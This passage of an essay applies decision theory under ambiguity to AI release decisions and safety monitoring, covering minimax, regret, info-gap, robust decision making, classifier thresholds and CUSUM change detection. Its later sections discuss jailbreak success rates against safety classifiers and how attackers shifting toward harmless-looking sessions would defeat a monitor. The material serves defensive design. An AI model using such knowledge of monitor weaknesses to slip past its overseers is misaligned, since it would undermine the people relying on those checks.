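Someone who foresees this would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow. Beforehand, they value each bet at its worst average payoff, which is about $67 for "black or yellow" and about $33 for "red or yellow". If every dollar matters equally to them, they should be willing to pay up to $33 to avoid free information.

The person could resolve to carry out the original plan whatever they learn, but then money they have already spent can affect their choices. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, adapted to the colours above, a player can pay $3 so that a yellow ball also wins $10. A maxmin player who pays will plan to bet on black. If the price were $4, the player would decline and plan to bet on red. If the ball then turns out not to be yellow, the player faces the same choice between red and black in both cases, with the same information and prizes, but bets differently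 because of the $3 already spent.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the usual answers are an understandable mistake. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so avoiding unknown odds is a good habit. People then apply this habit to an urn that nobody is manipulating. Halevy's results fit this account. Of the participants who treated a two-stage lottery as equal to a simple one with the same overall odds, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of the other participants were averse to it. However, only about one participant in six was in the first group, and a correlation can't show that better arithmetic would have changed anyone's choices.

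Nate Soares objects that maxmin expected utility isn't even reliably cautious, because it guards only against uncertainty that the chooser labels as ambiguous. As an invented example, suppose a system has a fault with unknown probability. Plan A has a known 5 per cent chance of losing 190 and otherwise loses nothing, whether or not the fault exists. Plan B loses 10 if the fault exists and 1 if it doesn't. The worst expected loss is 9.5 for plan A and 10 for plan B, so the rule selects plan A, despite its one in twenty chance of a disaster and the fact that plan B never loses more than 10. Soares thinks a person who wants to avoid disasters should assign them larger losses and then minimise ordinary expected loss.

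Very wide sets of priors also lead to strange refusals. If a tennis match is over but you haven't heard the result, you might say the right probability that Anna won is either 0 or 1, and put both in your set. Under the maxmin rule, you would then refuse a bet at a billion to one on either player, because under one of your priors that player has certainly lost.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that the reversals result from a reasonable trade-off. No theory can allow every attitude to ambiguity, have people decide by looking only at what may still happen, and have them always carry out their plans. Someone who gives up the last of these will sometimes change course and, knowing this, may want to commit to a plan in advance. If they could, more information would never make them worse off, since they could always plan to ignore it. They avoid information in the urn example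 only because they can't trust themselves to stick to the plan afterwards. Siniscalchi adds that if people have thought hard about these consequences and still accept them, it is the critics who should be embarrassed.

*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) defends departures from Savage on different grounds. It argues that when someone has no information, any prior they choose is arbitrary, and it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. It treats rationality as a compromise between being consistent and being able to justify one's beliefs. It also argues that Savage's axioms are more compelling when the states are naturally given than when an analyst has constructed them. The states in the running table ("sound", "flawed" and "dangerous") are constructed, so the axioms are less compelling there.

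This is a better defence than Siniscalchi's for a decision that affects other people. Someone betting their own money can treat a dislike of ambiguity as a matter of taste, but a developer can't cite its board's tastes to justify withholding a medical system from a million patients. It can reasonably point out that the evidence doesn't support any one prior, and that the chosen option does tolerably well under every serious candidate. But if a better test could settle the matter without much effort or expense, then by the same argument the developer must run it.

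The reversals are also less of a threat in the running table than in the urn, because the highest value of d is the worst case for every option and for every plan that uses the earlier pre-release test. A developer whose range for d is 0.1 to 5 per cent therefore behaves like a Bayesian who puts d at 5 per cent, and never pays to avoid information. Reversals become possible when different options do badly under different priors, as bets on red and black do. A release board in that position can protect itself by deciding before a test what it will do after each result, and by making that decision hard to change.

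### Ambiguity when people adopt AI

Developers also need to know how customers will react to unknown risks. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, gave 610 people a choice between two baskets in a simulated online shop. The standard basket paid 20 coins. A basket personalised by an AI system paid 35 but required personal data, and if the data leaked, a pricing algorithm would later charge 30 coins more. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, and others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent. In a neutral version, a random surcharge with the same odds and cost replaced the leak.

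When participants knew the odds, about half chose the AI system in every version. When they didn't, 56 per cent chose it in the neutral version, 42 per cent when a leak would expose their preferences, and 34 per cent when a leak would expose details such as age and income.

Ambiguity about money alone can't explain this drop, since unknown odds did not reduce adoption in the neutral version. The maxmin rule doesn't predict a refusal on financial grounds either, because even at a 50 per cent chance of a leak, the AI basket was worth 35 − 15 = 20 coins on average, the same as the standard one. Participants said they would feel more betrayed by a leak than by an unlucky surcharge. Erlei and colleagues suggest that unknown odds led people to fear the worst about the leak, and that the prospect of feeling betrayed was then enough to change their decision.

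Participants could also bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The guarantee was worth at most 15 coins, but participants who had used the AI system bid 17.7 on average. They overbid whether or not they knew the odds. Publishing failure rates may therefore reassure some customers, but these participants were willing to pay for certainty, which is harder for a developer to provide. The stakes were small, and nobody knows whether a hospital buying a diagnostic system would react the same way.

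A further experiment, *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice* (2026), is due to finish at the end of December 2026. Participants estimate the calories in photographed meals and then see an AI system's estimate. The researchers vary how they describe the system's accuracy while keeping its expected accuracy the same, to find out whether ambiguity causes people's reluctance to take the advice.

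AI systems can be ambiguity-averse too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested chose a known 50/50 gamble over an urn with unknown odds nearly every time, far more consistently than people do. Some of the models were small, such as Qwen3-4B, and larger models may behave differently. A developer who uses a language model to help compare release options should still check whether it favours the familiar option only because the odds look clearer.

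### When holding back is the ambiguous choice

Ellsberg noticed that his rule would tend to favour whatever people were already doing, because they believe they know the odds of familiar activities. He warned that this confidence may come from ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". The running table makes holding look like the bet on red by assuming that it always loses exactly 10. But the developer may not know how many people would have benefited from the system, what they will use instead, or whether a less careful company will win them over.

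Suppose the range for d reaches 60 per cent. Maxmin expected utility then favours holding, which has a worst expected loss of 10, against 12.24 for a staged release. Now suppose that if the developer holds, a rival may fill the gap with a worse product, adding a loss of 20, and that a staged release would prevent this. If the chance of this could be as high as 30 per cent, the worst expected loss from holding rises to 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16. The rule then favours staged release, as it would with any upper limit above about 11 per cent. As with the careless rival in the minimax example, a developer eager to release has an incentive to exaggerate this chance, so estimates of it should face the same scrutiny as estimates of danger.

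A developer should therefore write down a range for the consequences of every option, including doing nothing, before deciding which one is ambiguous. Which option is ambiguous can also change over time. Before release, the familiar option is to withhold the system. After a year of use, leaving it running has become familiar, and the unknowns include how switching it off would affect the people and businesses that depend on it. A developer who delayed the release out of dislike for ambiguity could then delay a withdrawal for the same reason.

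## Choosing an option that is good enough in many cases

A chooser who finds minimax too pessimistic but can't defend a single prior can look for an option that does tolerably well in every state. Minimax regret and robust satisficing are two ways to do this. In the running table, both can favour a staged release, but minimax regret depends on which other options are available, and robust satisficing depends on what the chooser counts as good enough.

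### Minimising the largest regret

An option's regret in a state is its loss there minus the smallest loss that any option has there. Minimax regret selects the option a that achieves

min over a of [ max over s of ( L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s) ) ].

In the running table, the smallest losses are 0 if the system is sound, 6 if it is flawed and 10 if it is dangerous. Subtracting each one from the losses in its column gives the regrets.

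| | Sound | Flawed | Dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Staged release | 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Full release | 0 | 14 | 190 | 190 |

The developer should therefore stage the release. Manski has long favoured this rule, and Dominitz and Manski explain that it is appealing because an option's largest regret measures how far it can fall short of the best choice, whatever the true state. A developer who stages the release can tell critics that even perfect knowledge could not have improved the result by more than 8 points.

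Regret excludes harm that no option could have prevented. In the earlier example with a careless rival, minimax selected full release because of a single column of large losses. The regrets in that column are only 40 for holding, 10 for staging and 0 for full release. Staged release now has the smallest maximum regret, at 10, compared with 40 for holding and 190 for full release, so a terrible state that the developer can barely influence no longer determines the choice.

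The rule also gives the developer a reason to run tests. If the developer runs the pre-release test described earlier, holds the release after a flag and stages it otherwise, the regrets are 3.35, 0.2 and 1.6. The test cuts the largest regret from 8 to 3.35, whereas it changed nothing under minimax.

Minimax regret still ignores how likely each state is. If staging a dangerous system lost 21 instead of 18, the regret from staging would be 11, and under this rule the developer who had no test should hold, even if the chance of danger were one in a million.

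### Hedging when the data cannot settle the question

The developer can reduce the largest regret further by staging the release in a share q of its markets and holding in the rest. Suppose the losses divide in the same proportion. The regret is then 10 − 7q if the system is sound and 8q if it is dangerous. These are equal when q is two thirds, which makes the largest regret about 5.3. This hedge makes sense for harms that affect one user at a time, but not if access in a single market is enough to cause a catastrophe.

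Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that minimax regret sometimes requires a hedge. In their main example, a policymaker has noisy estimates of a policy's effect in several countries and must decide whether to adopt it in another. The effects in any two countries can differ by no more than a known limit, which is larger for countries that are less alike. If the limit for the country most similar to the policymaker's is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, the only minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. If the limit is larger, infinitely many rules minimize the largest possible regret, but none of them adopts the policy for everyone when a weighted sum of the estimates passes some cut-off and for nobody otherwise.

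Tied rules can give different advice about the same data. In an example with figures based on an earlier empirical study, when the estimated benefit in the most similar country is 19, one rule gives the policy to everyone and another gives it to about 91 per cent of people. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that divides the population least often, because officials may not want to choose at random who gets the policy.

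A developer faces much the same problem if it has tested a system only in hospitals unlike those of its customers. Larger tests in the same hospitals would make a tie more likely, because they would reduce the standard error without changing how much the customers' hospitals might differ from the tested ones.

### When removing an option changes the choice

Suppose a regulator bans full release. The developer never intended to choose it, but the ban still changes the regrets, because the smallest available loss if the system is sound rises from 0 to 3, the loss from staging.

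| | Sound | Flawed | Dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Under minimax regret, the developer should now hold back the system. A defender of the rule can reply that regret measures missed opportunities, and that the ban removed one. The ban reduced the gain missed by holding back a sound system from 10 to 7. This reply is coherent, but the developer would struggle to explain to a hospital that it can't have restricted access because the regulator banned unrestricted access.

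The choice is also easy to manipulate, because someone who wants to hold can drop full release from the memo as unrealistic, and someone who wants to stage can put it back. A developer can check for this by removing each losing option in turn and recalculating the regrets. The plan that uses the pre-release test passes this check. It is the best plan whether or not full release is on the list, with a largest regret of 3.35 when it is and 1.6 when it isn't.

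### Setting a standard and seeing how far it holds

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people can't compare every option the way theories of optimal choice require. Instead, they set a level they would be happy with, look at options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. A house seller satisfices by accepting the first offer above a set price.

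Robust satisficing means choosing an option that would still meet a set standard if the chooser's estimates were badly wrong. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that it is not a way of searching, since the chooser compares all the options side by side. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as the norm for rational choice when trying to maximise expected value would be self-deceptive.

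Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a mathematical version called info-gap theory. The chooser starts with a best estimate of the probabilities and a requirement, here the highest acceptable expected loss, Lc. Let U(h) be the set of all probabilities that differ from the estimate by at most h. The robustness of option a is

the largest h such that EL(a, p) ≤ Lc for every p in U(h),

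and the chooser takes the option with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the developer starts with the earlier probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, but worries that some of the 0.90 for "sound" belongs with "dangerous". If the true probabilities move h from "sound" to "dangerous", the expected loss is 3.54 + 15h for staging and 5.60 + 200h for full release. Holding always loses 10. The table shows the largest h at which each option still meets each of three requirements.

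| Highest acceptable expected loss | Hold | Staged release | Full release | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never qualifies | Never qualifies | Never qualifies | None |
| 6 | Never qualifies | 0.16 | 0.002 | Staged |
| 12 | 0.90 (any shift) | 0.56 | 0.032 | Hold |

Relaxing the requirement from 6 to 12 makes the choice more cautious. Holding has a known result, so once that result meets the requirement, no error in the probabilities can change that. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) describes this as a general feature of choosing between a familiar technology and a promising but uncertain one. The chooser should keep the familiar technology if it reliably meets the need and switch if it doesn't.

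A demanding requirement can therefore lead a developer to gamble. If its best estimate of danger is 0.5 per cent instead of 2, the expected loss is 2.6 for full release and about 3.3 for staging. A developer that insists on an expected loss of at most 3 can choose only full release, but the loss will exceed 3 if the estimate is too low by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Ben-Haim also argues that the most robust option is often the one most likely to meet the requirement, even though the chooser never assigns probabilities to the errors. The simplest case is when the result of holding is certain. Holding is then sure to meet a requirement of 12 and sure to miss a requirement of 6, where every other option is at least as likely to succeed. Ben-Haim says this extends to many, but not all, cases in which both results are uncertain.

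This is a good argument for a chooser who cares only about passing or failing, but most developers should also care by how much they pass or fail. With a requirement of 12, holding has an expected loss about 6.5 points higher than staging, on the developer's own best estimate. In return, holding protects the developer against an error of more than 56 percentage points in the probability of danger. Few people would accept that much extra expected loss to guard against so large an error unless they had little faith in the estimate.

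Info-gap theory also has a method for seeking good surprises, which *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020), a set of lecture notes, calls opportune windfalling. The chooser names a result better than expected and picks the option that needs the smallest error in the estimate to reach it. If the developer hoped for an expected loss of 3, full release would reach it if the true probability of danger were 0.7 per cent instead of 2, while staging would not reach it even if there were no danger. Ben-Haim suggests using this measure to break ties between options that are about equally robust.

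### Who decides what is good enough

With the original estimate, any requirement from 3.54 to just below 10 leads the developer to stage the release. A requirement of 10 or more leads it to hold, and no option meets a requirement below 3.54. Whoever sets the requirement therefore largely determines the decision, as does whoever defines "acceptable" when a company promises to keep risk "acceptable".

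Ben-Haim bases the requirement on what the chooser needs. A regulator may have set a limit, such as a failure probability below one in a million per year, or a firm's owner may want to be confident that the firm will last another 40 years. An AI developer seldom has so clear a requirement, and its own needs are a poor guide for setting one when other people would bear most of the harm.

A regulator, or a board that includes representatives of users and outsiders, is better placed to set the standard, and should set it early. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of risk criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks. If a developer chooses the standard after seeing the test results, it can pick one that its preferred option already meets.

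One defensible standard is that releasing the system should be better than not releasing it, which in the running table means an expected loss below 10. Staging meets that standard until the probability of danger reaches about 45 per cent, the same breakpoint we found by comparing expected losses. But if the board knows of a better way to deliver the same benefits, it should set a higher standard.

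### The charge that info-gap is minimax in disguise

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap theory for years. Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, proves that it is a special case of Wald's maximin. The proof turns the problem into a game:

1. The chooser picks an option and an amount of error, h.
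2. Nature picks the worst probabilities it can find within h of the estimate.
3. If the option still meets the requirement, the chooser's payoff is h. If not, it is minus infinity.

A chooser who follows maximin in this game picks the option with the largest h at which Nature can't make it fail. The info-gap method picks the same option.

Ben-Haim replies that the two methods are used to answer different questions. Analysts use minimax to find how bad the worst case is, so they need a meaningful worst case. They use info-gap to find how wrong the estimates can be before the result is unacceptable, which they can do without knowing the largest possible error. In an earlier paper, Davidovitch and Ben-Haim compared info-gap with a version of minimax in which the analyst fixes the amount of error in advance. Sniedovich objects that minimax does not require the analyst to fix it.

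Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but the point matters less in practice than the phrase "in disguise" suggests. The payoff in this game is the amount of error the chooser can tolerate, not the loss from the decision. So a developer using info-gap can stage the release when the requirement is 6, while one applying minimax to the losses must hold. The two methods agree in the running table once the requirement is 10 or more, because holding then meets the requirement under every possible prior.

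Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) calls info-gap an incautious approach to severe uncertainty because it measures robustness outwards from an estimate. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth, so how a decision performs near it may matter little. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) describes a case in which info-gap ranks one decision as more robust than another, although the first fails over most of the possible range and the second succeeds over most of it.

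In a similar, invented case, a developer expects its monitoring system to flag 1,000 conversations a day for human review, but the number could be anything up to 100,000. Under plan A, the company's own staff can review 1,200, and an outside firm takes over if there are more than 1,300, so the plan fails only between those two numbers. Under plan B, a larger staff can review 1,500, but there is no outside firm. As the number rises above the estimate, plan A first fails after an error of 200 and plan B after an error of 500. Info-gap therefore ranks plan B as more robust, even though plan A can handle almost every number in the range and plan B very few.

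Ben-Haim answers that analysts have to start from the models they have. The larger an option's robustness, the wider the range around the estimate over which they can be confident in it, and they must judge for themselves whether it is large. This reply is fair when the tolerable error is larger than any error people seriously expect. It doesn't help much with the two monitoring plans, because an error of 500 is tiny compared with the possible range.

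The objection matters little for the running table, because the expected losses of staging and full release both rise steadily with the probability of danger. Once either option fails the requirement, it fails at every higher probability too. A developer who isn't sure its problem is this simple should check the whole range of probabilities instead of stopping at the first failure.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

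Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, developed a way to do this around the year 2000, called robust decision making. Older scenario planning used two or three imagined futures, while this method uses a computer to simulate hundreds or thousands. An analysis usually goes through these steps:

1. Build a simulation that links policies to results, and list some candidate policies.
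2. Set a plausible range for each uncertain input.
3. Run every policy in a large number of futures drawn from those ranges.
4. Use a search algorithm to find the combinations of inputs that best explain where a policy fails.
5. Revise the policy or add a new one to deal with those failures, and run the simulation again.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application, published in 2000, in which David Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should add subsidies for energy-saving technology to a carbon tax. The simulation followed a varied population of energy users whose choices affected the economy and one another. Robalino and Lempert generated 1,611 plausible combinations of inputs, identified the five inputs that mattered most and compared the regrets of a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.

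The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either the technology became much cheaper to produce at scale or people learned about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert also mapped the results by probability and found the combination preferable when severe climate damage and these departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely. Policymakers could use that result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

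A developer could examine a staged release in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss from staging a dangerous system is 4, plus 2 for each day it takes to withdraw it. The 18 in the running table then corresponds to seven days. The expected loss must be at most 6, and the probability of the flawed state is still 0.08. If the probability of danger is 5 per cent, the plan meets the requirement as long as withdrawal takes no more than 27 days. At 20 per cent, the limit is only about six days. The plan fails when danger is likely and withdrawal is slow, and the developer can work on making withdrawal faster.

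The developer might add an automatic cut-off that ends access within four days of the first sign of trouble. The cut-off would sometimes interrupt access to a system that is sound, which raises the loss in that state from 3 to 3.5. The revised plan meets the requirement up to a probability of danger of about 27 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a seven-day withdrawal. A developer using minimax or expected loss could also have thought of the cut-off, but both methods are usually applied to a fixed list of options, whereas the search for failures is meant to produce better options.

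Lempert and colleagues say that their method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to settle, and does not determine the best strategy. The simulation covers only the kinds of failure that its designers thought to include. There is little evidence about whether the method improves results, because the policies it has helped to shape will play out over decades. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing studies instead examine how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them. AI developers could learn more quickly, since they can compare a plan's predicted failures with what happens in the months after a release.

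### Treating priors as voters

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by comparing a set of priors to a group of voters. Suppose five advisers put the probability of danger at 0.5, 2, 5, 10 and 60 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad object to maxmin expected utility because it would base the decision on the most extreme of these estimates.

The developer could instead let each adviser vote for the option with the lowest expected loss. Staging gets three votes, and full release and holding get one each. This is close to a rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, which selects the option that is best under the largest share of possible priors. But suppose the developer splits staged release into three options, for hospitals, universities and banks, and each of the three middle advisers prefers a different one. Every option now has one vote, although three of the five advisers still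 prefer some form of staging.

Approval voting avoids this problem because voters can support every option they find acceptable. If advisers approve any option with an expected loss of at most 6, staging gets four votes, full release gets two and holding gets none. Three versions of staging with similar losses would each get four votes. Robust satisficing works in a similar way, by counting the priors under which each option is good enough.

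For this to work, the standard must not depend on which options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret scores that RAND's researchers usually use, since removing a losing option can change the winner, as it did after the ban on full release. With a fixed limit of 6, the ban changes nothing. RAND's researchers prefer regret because decision-makers want a choice that won't look foolish in hindsight next to the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard matters more, especially when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, everyone's regret would be zero, but it would still be a catastrophe.

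Mogensen and Thorstad are less sure about an objection to counting the priors at all. To say that an option is acceptable under "more" priors, the chooser must measure how many there are, and that measure looks like a probability. If each of the five advisers counts equally, a Bayesian can average their estimates to get a 15.5 per cent probability of danger, then minimise expected loss. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a set of priors may describe an imprecise state of mind rather than a list of candidates of which exactly one is correct, in which case a measure of the set is not a probability. They admit that this reply fits poorly with researchers' habit of calling the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

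Someone who counts states instead of priors can't give this reply, because exactly one state is true. They are in effect treating the states as equally likely, so they face the earlier problem with splitting columns again. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that some other voting method, one without a standard of acceptability, might be better than approval voting.

A release board can avoid some of this difficulty by looking at who approves of each option as well as how many do. In the example, the only adviser who doesn't approve of staging puts the danger at 60 per cent and doesn't approve of holding or full release either. The board can ask for the reasons behind that estimate, and whether any plan not yet on the list would be acceptable if the estimate were right.

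## Setting alarm thresholds for a deployed system

In the running table, staging a dangerous system loses only 18, assuming the developer notices the trouble in time. Developers usually look for trouble with a classifier, a program trained to recognise harmful use, which scores each session. They block any session that scores above a chosen threshold, or send it to a person for review. A lower threshold means more false alarms, in which the classifier flags something harmless, and fewer misses, in which it fails to flag something harmful.

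Choosing an alarm threshold is like making the release decision on a small scale, except that the threshold applies to millions of sessions. The developer can count many of the resulting errors and correct its probability estimates, so they are easier to defend than estimates made before a release.

### Deriving the threshold

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a session is harmful, given its score. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the session then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and allowing it has an expected loss of p × M. Blocking is better when

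(1 − p) × F < p × M, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If missing a harmful session does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should block any session with more than a 1 in 501 chance (about 0.2 per cent) of being harmful. A developer who follows this rule will knowingly block many sessions that are almost certainly harmless. The harm from a miss should include only what blocking would prevent, so it is smaller if the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. The approval standard for new drugs used the same kind of threshold.

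Suppose, with invented figures, that the scores of harmless sessions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and those of harmful sessions one with mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. One session in 10,000 is harmful. The developer can find the Bayesian threshold in four steps:

1. A score of x is exp(4x − 8) times as likely to come from a harmful session as from a harmless one. At a score of 2 the two are equally likely.
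2. Before seeing the score, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 9,999.
3. Blocking is worthwhile once the odds reach 1 to 500, so the score must be about 20 times as likely to come from a harmful session.
4. Solving exp(4x − 8) = 20 gives x ≈ 2.75.

A minimax developer chooses the threshold that makes the larger of two average losses as small as possible, the loss on harmless sessions or the loss on harmful ones. This choice doesn't use the base rate, which is the share of sessions that are harmful. Raising the threshold increases the loss on harmful sessions and lowering it increases the loss on harmless ones, so the best threshold is where the two losses are equal, at about 0.70.

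| Per million sessions | Bayesian, 2.75 | Minimax, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sessions blocked | 0.3% (about 3,000) | 24% (about 242,000) |
| Harmful sessions missed | 10.5% (about 11 of 100) | 0.05% (about 1 in 2,000) |
| Total loss, where a false alarm counts as 1 | about 8,300 | about 242,000 |

The average loss is about 29 times as high with the minimax threshold as with the Bayesian one. The minimax threshold would be the right choice for someone who believed that 27 per cent of sessions were harmful, which is the least favourable prior here. In every million sessions, it stops about ten more harmful ones than the Bayesian threshold does and blocks about 239,000 more harmless ones. That is roughly 23,000 false alarms for each extra harmful session stopped, but the developer thinks preventing a miss is worth only 500 false alarms.

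A Bayesian developer would also block many sessions if the stakes were high enough. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, the Bayesian threshold would fall to about 0.85, and the developer would block about 20 per cent of harmless sessions. That might be reasonable for a narrow set of requests, such as those about making a nerve agent, but it would make a general chatbot close to useless.

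### When the base rate cannot be trusted

The minimax threshold keeps the average loss at about 0.24 per session whatever share of sessions is harmful, while the loss from a fixed threshold of 2.75 grows with that share. The two losses are equal when about one session in 220 is harmful, 45 times the assumed rate. The minimax threshold is therefore worth its higher loss at the assumed rate only if harmful use could plausibly rise that much before the developer could respond.

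Attackers adapt, and they will return in greater numbers to a service where they have succeeded, so last month's attack rate may be a poor guide to next month's. A new service has no attack record to go on. On a specialised tool with few users, one organised group could account for a large share of the traffic. In such cases the minimax threshold is a sensible choice, and the developer can apply it only to the exposed part of the service.

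Often the developer can at least bound the rate of harmful sessions. Suppose it is confident that the rate is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Under maxmin expected utility, it should act as if the highest rate were true, which puts the threshold at about 2.17. This blocks 1.5 per cent of harmless sessions and misses 3.4 per cent of harmful ones. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the average loss is about twice the lowest possible, compared with 29 times without the bounds.

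Neither approach helps much if attackers learn to look harmless. If the average score of harmful sessions fell from 4 to 2, a threshold of 2.75 would miss 77 per cent of them, and a recalculated minimax threshold would block about 83 per cent of harmless sessions. The developer would do better to improve the classifier.

Another compromise keeps worst-case reasoning but limits it to plausible outcomes. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider a chooser whose model supplies a set of possible outcomes and a guarantee that the truth lies outside the set with probability at most α. They prove that the highest expected loss consistent with the guarantee is

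worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if the worst loss outside is larger. The chooser picks the action for which this total is lowest. When α is 0, the chooser looks only at the worst case inside the set. As α grows, disasters outside it matter more.

If the monitor's set for a session contains only "harmless", blocking the session has a worst loss of 1, and allowing it has a worst expected loss of 500α. Allowing it has the lower worst-case loss only if α is below 0.2 per cent. With the customary α of 5 per cent, the developer would have to block every session, including those labelled harmless.

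A stricter guarantee isn't enough if it holds only on average over all sessions, as these guarantees usually do in practice. In this example, a monitor that labelled every session harmless would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but would miss every harmful session. Wang and Dobriban report that their method reduced critical mistakes in medical and other safety-critical tasks even with average guarantees. But a developer looking for rare events such as serious misuse should ask for a separate guarantee on harmful sessions.

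### Error rates of classifiers in use

Anthropic uses classifiers to guard its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to help with something its safeguards should prevent. In automated tests of the first version, 86 per cent of advanced jailbreaks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers therefore stopped roughly 95 per cent of the attempts that Claude would not have refused itself.

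Anthropic also found no statistically significant rise in refusals on ordinary traffic, but a difference too small to show up clearly in a test sample can still annoy many people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts the refusal rate at 0.38 per cent, or 3,800 in every million, and reports that this rate and a 23 per cent increase in computation limited the system's use in deployment.

The 0.38 per cent figure is close to the 0.3 per cent of harmless sessions that the Bayesian developer blocks in the worked example. If 0.38 per cent was hard to accept in a real product, nobody is likely to run a general chatbot that blocks 24 per cent of harmless sessions, as the minimax developer does.

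Anthropic then reduced both kinds of error by changing the design. A classifier that saw the request and the answer together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half when people tried to break it, but needed 50 per cent more computation. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a way to reduce that computation, in which a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal.

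United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the first stage of the final system, which reads signals inside the model as it answers, flags about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, or 55,000 in a million. The second stage examines those, and the system combines both scores before it decides. It needlessly refuses only 0.05 per cent of ordinary exchanges, or 500 in a million, compared with 3,800 before. It was also the most robust of the systems tested, and experts spent 1,736 hours attacking it.

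In the worked example, a second look greatly reduces both kinds of error. Suppose the first stage flags 5.5 per cent of harmless sessions, and a second classifier of the same quality makes errors unrelated to those of the first. With the best threshold for the combined score, the developer would block at most 0.04 per cent of harmless sessions and miss fewer than 2 per cent of harmful ones, compared with 0.3 and 10.5 per cent using one classifier. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

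Misses in real use are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody complains about a harmful session that went through. Test figures cover only the attacks that testers tried. The developer could have people read a random sample of unflagged sessions, but with the Bayesian threshold, a sample of 10,000 would contain a missed harmful session only about one time in ten. Reading the sessions that score just below the threshold is more efficient. In the worked example, about 20,000 sessions in every million score between 2 and 2.75, and these include about 8 of the 11 harmful sessions that the monitor misses.

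### Detecting a change over time

Some problems appear only as a pattern across many sessions. An update may make a system slightly less reliable, or a new kind of misuse may spread among users, without any single session looking unusual. The developer wants to detect such a change soon after it happens, and can err either by raising the alarm before anything has changed or by raising it late.

The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the Bayesian form of this problem in the early 1960s. The developer assumes a probability that the change will happen on any given day. Each day it updates the probability that the change has happened, and it raises the alarm when that probability passes a threshold. If the threshold is 90 per cent, at most one alarm in ten will be false, provided the starting assumptions are right. The more harm each day of delay does compared with a false alarm, the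 lower the threshold should be.

In 1971, Gary Lorden published a minimax form of the problem for people who can't say when a change is likely. The developer sets a minimum average time between false alarms, then looks for the rule that meets this limit with the shortest average delay when the change comes at the worst moment, after the most misleading run of data. That rule is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Lorden showed that it is nearly optimal when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal.

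CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Suppose a daily index of complaints and flagged sessions normally varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and would vary around 1 after a change. Each day the developer adds the index minus 0.5 to the total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches 4. The last column of the table shows Shiryaev's probability for the same invented data, assuming the developer puts the chance of a change on any given day at 1 per cent.

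| Day | Index | CUSUM total | Probability of a change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 31% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 58% |

CUSUM raises the alarm on the fifth day, though no single day was very unusual. A Bayesian with a 90 per cent threshold would wait for more evidence, because the probability that a change has happened is only 58 per cent by then. That probability would be 12 per cent if the developer had put the daily chance of a change at only 0.1 per cent. Someone with little idea how often changes happen therefore has a good reason to prefer CUSUM, which doesn't require that estimate.

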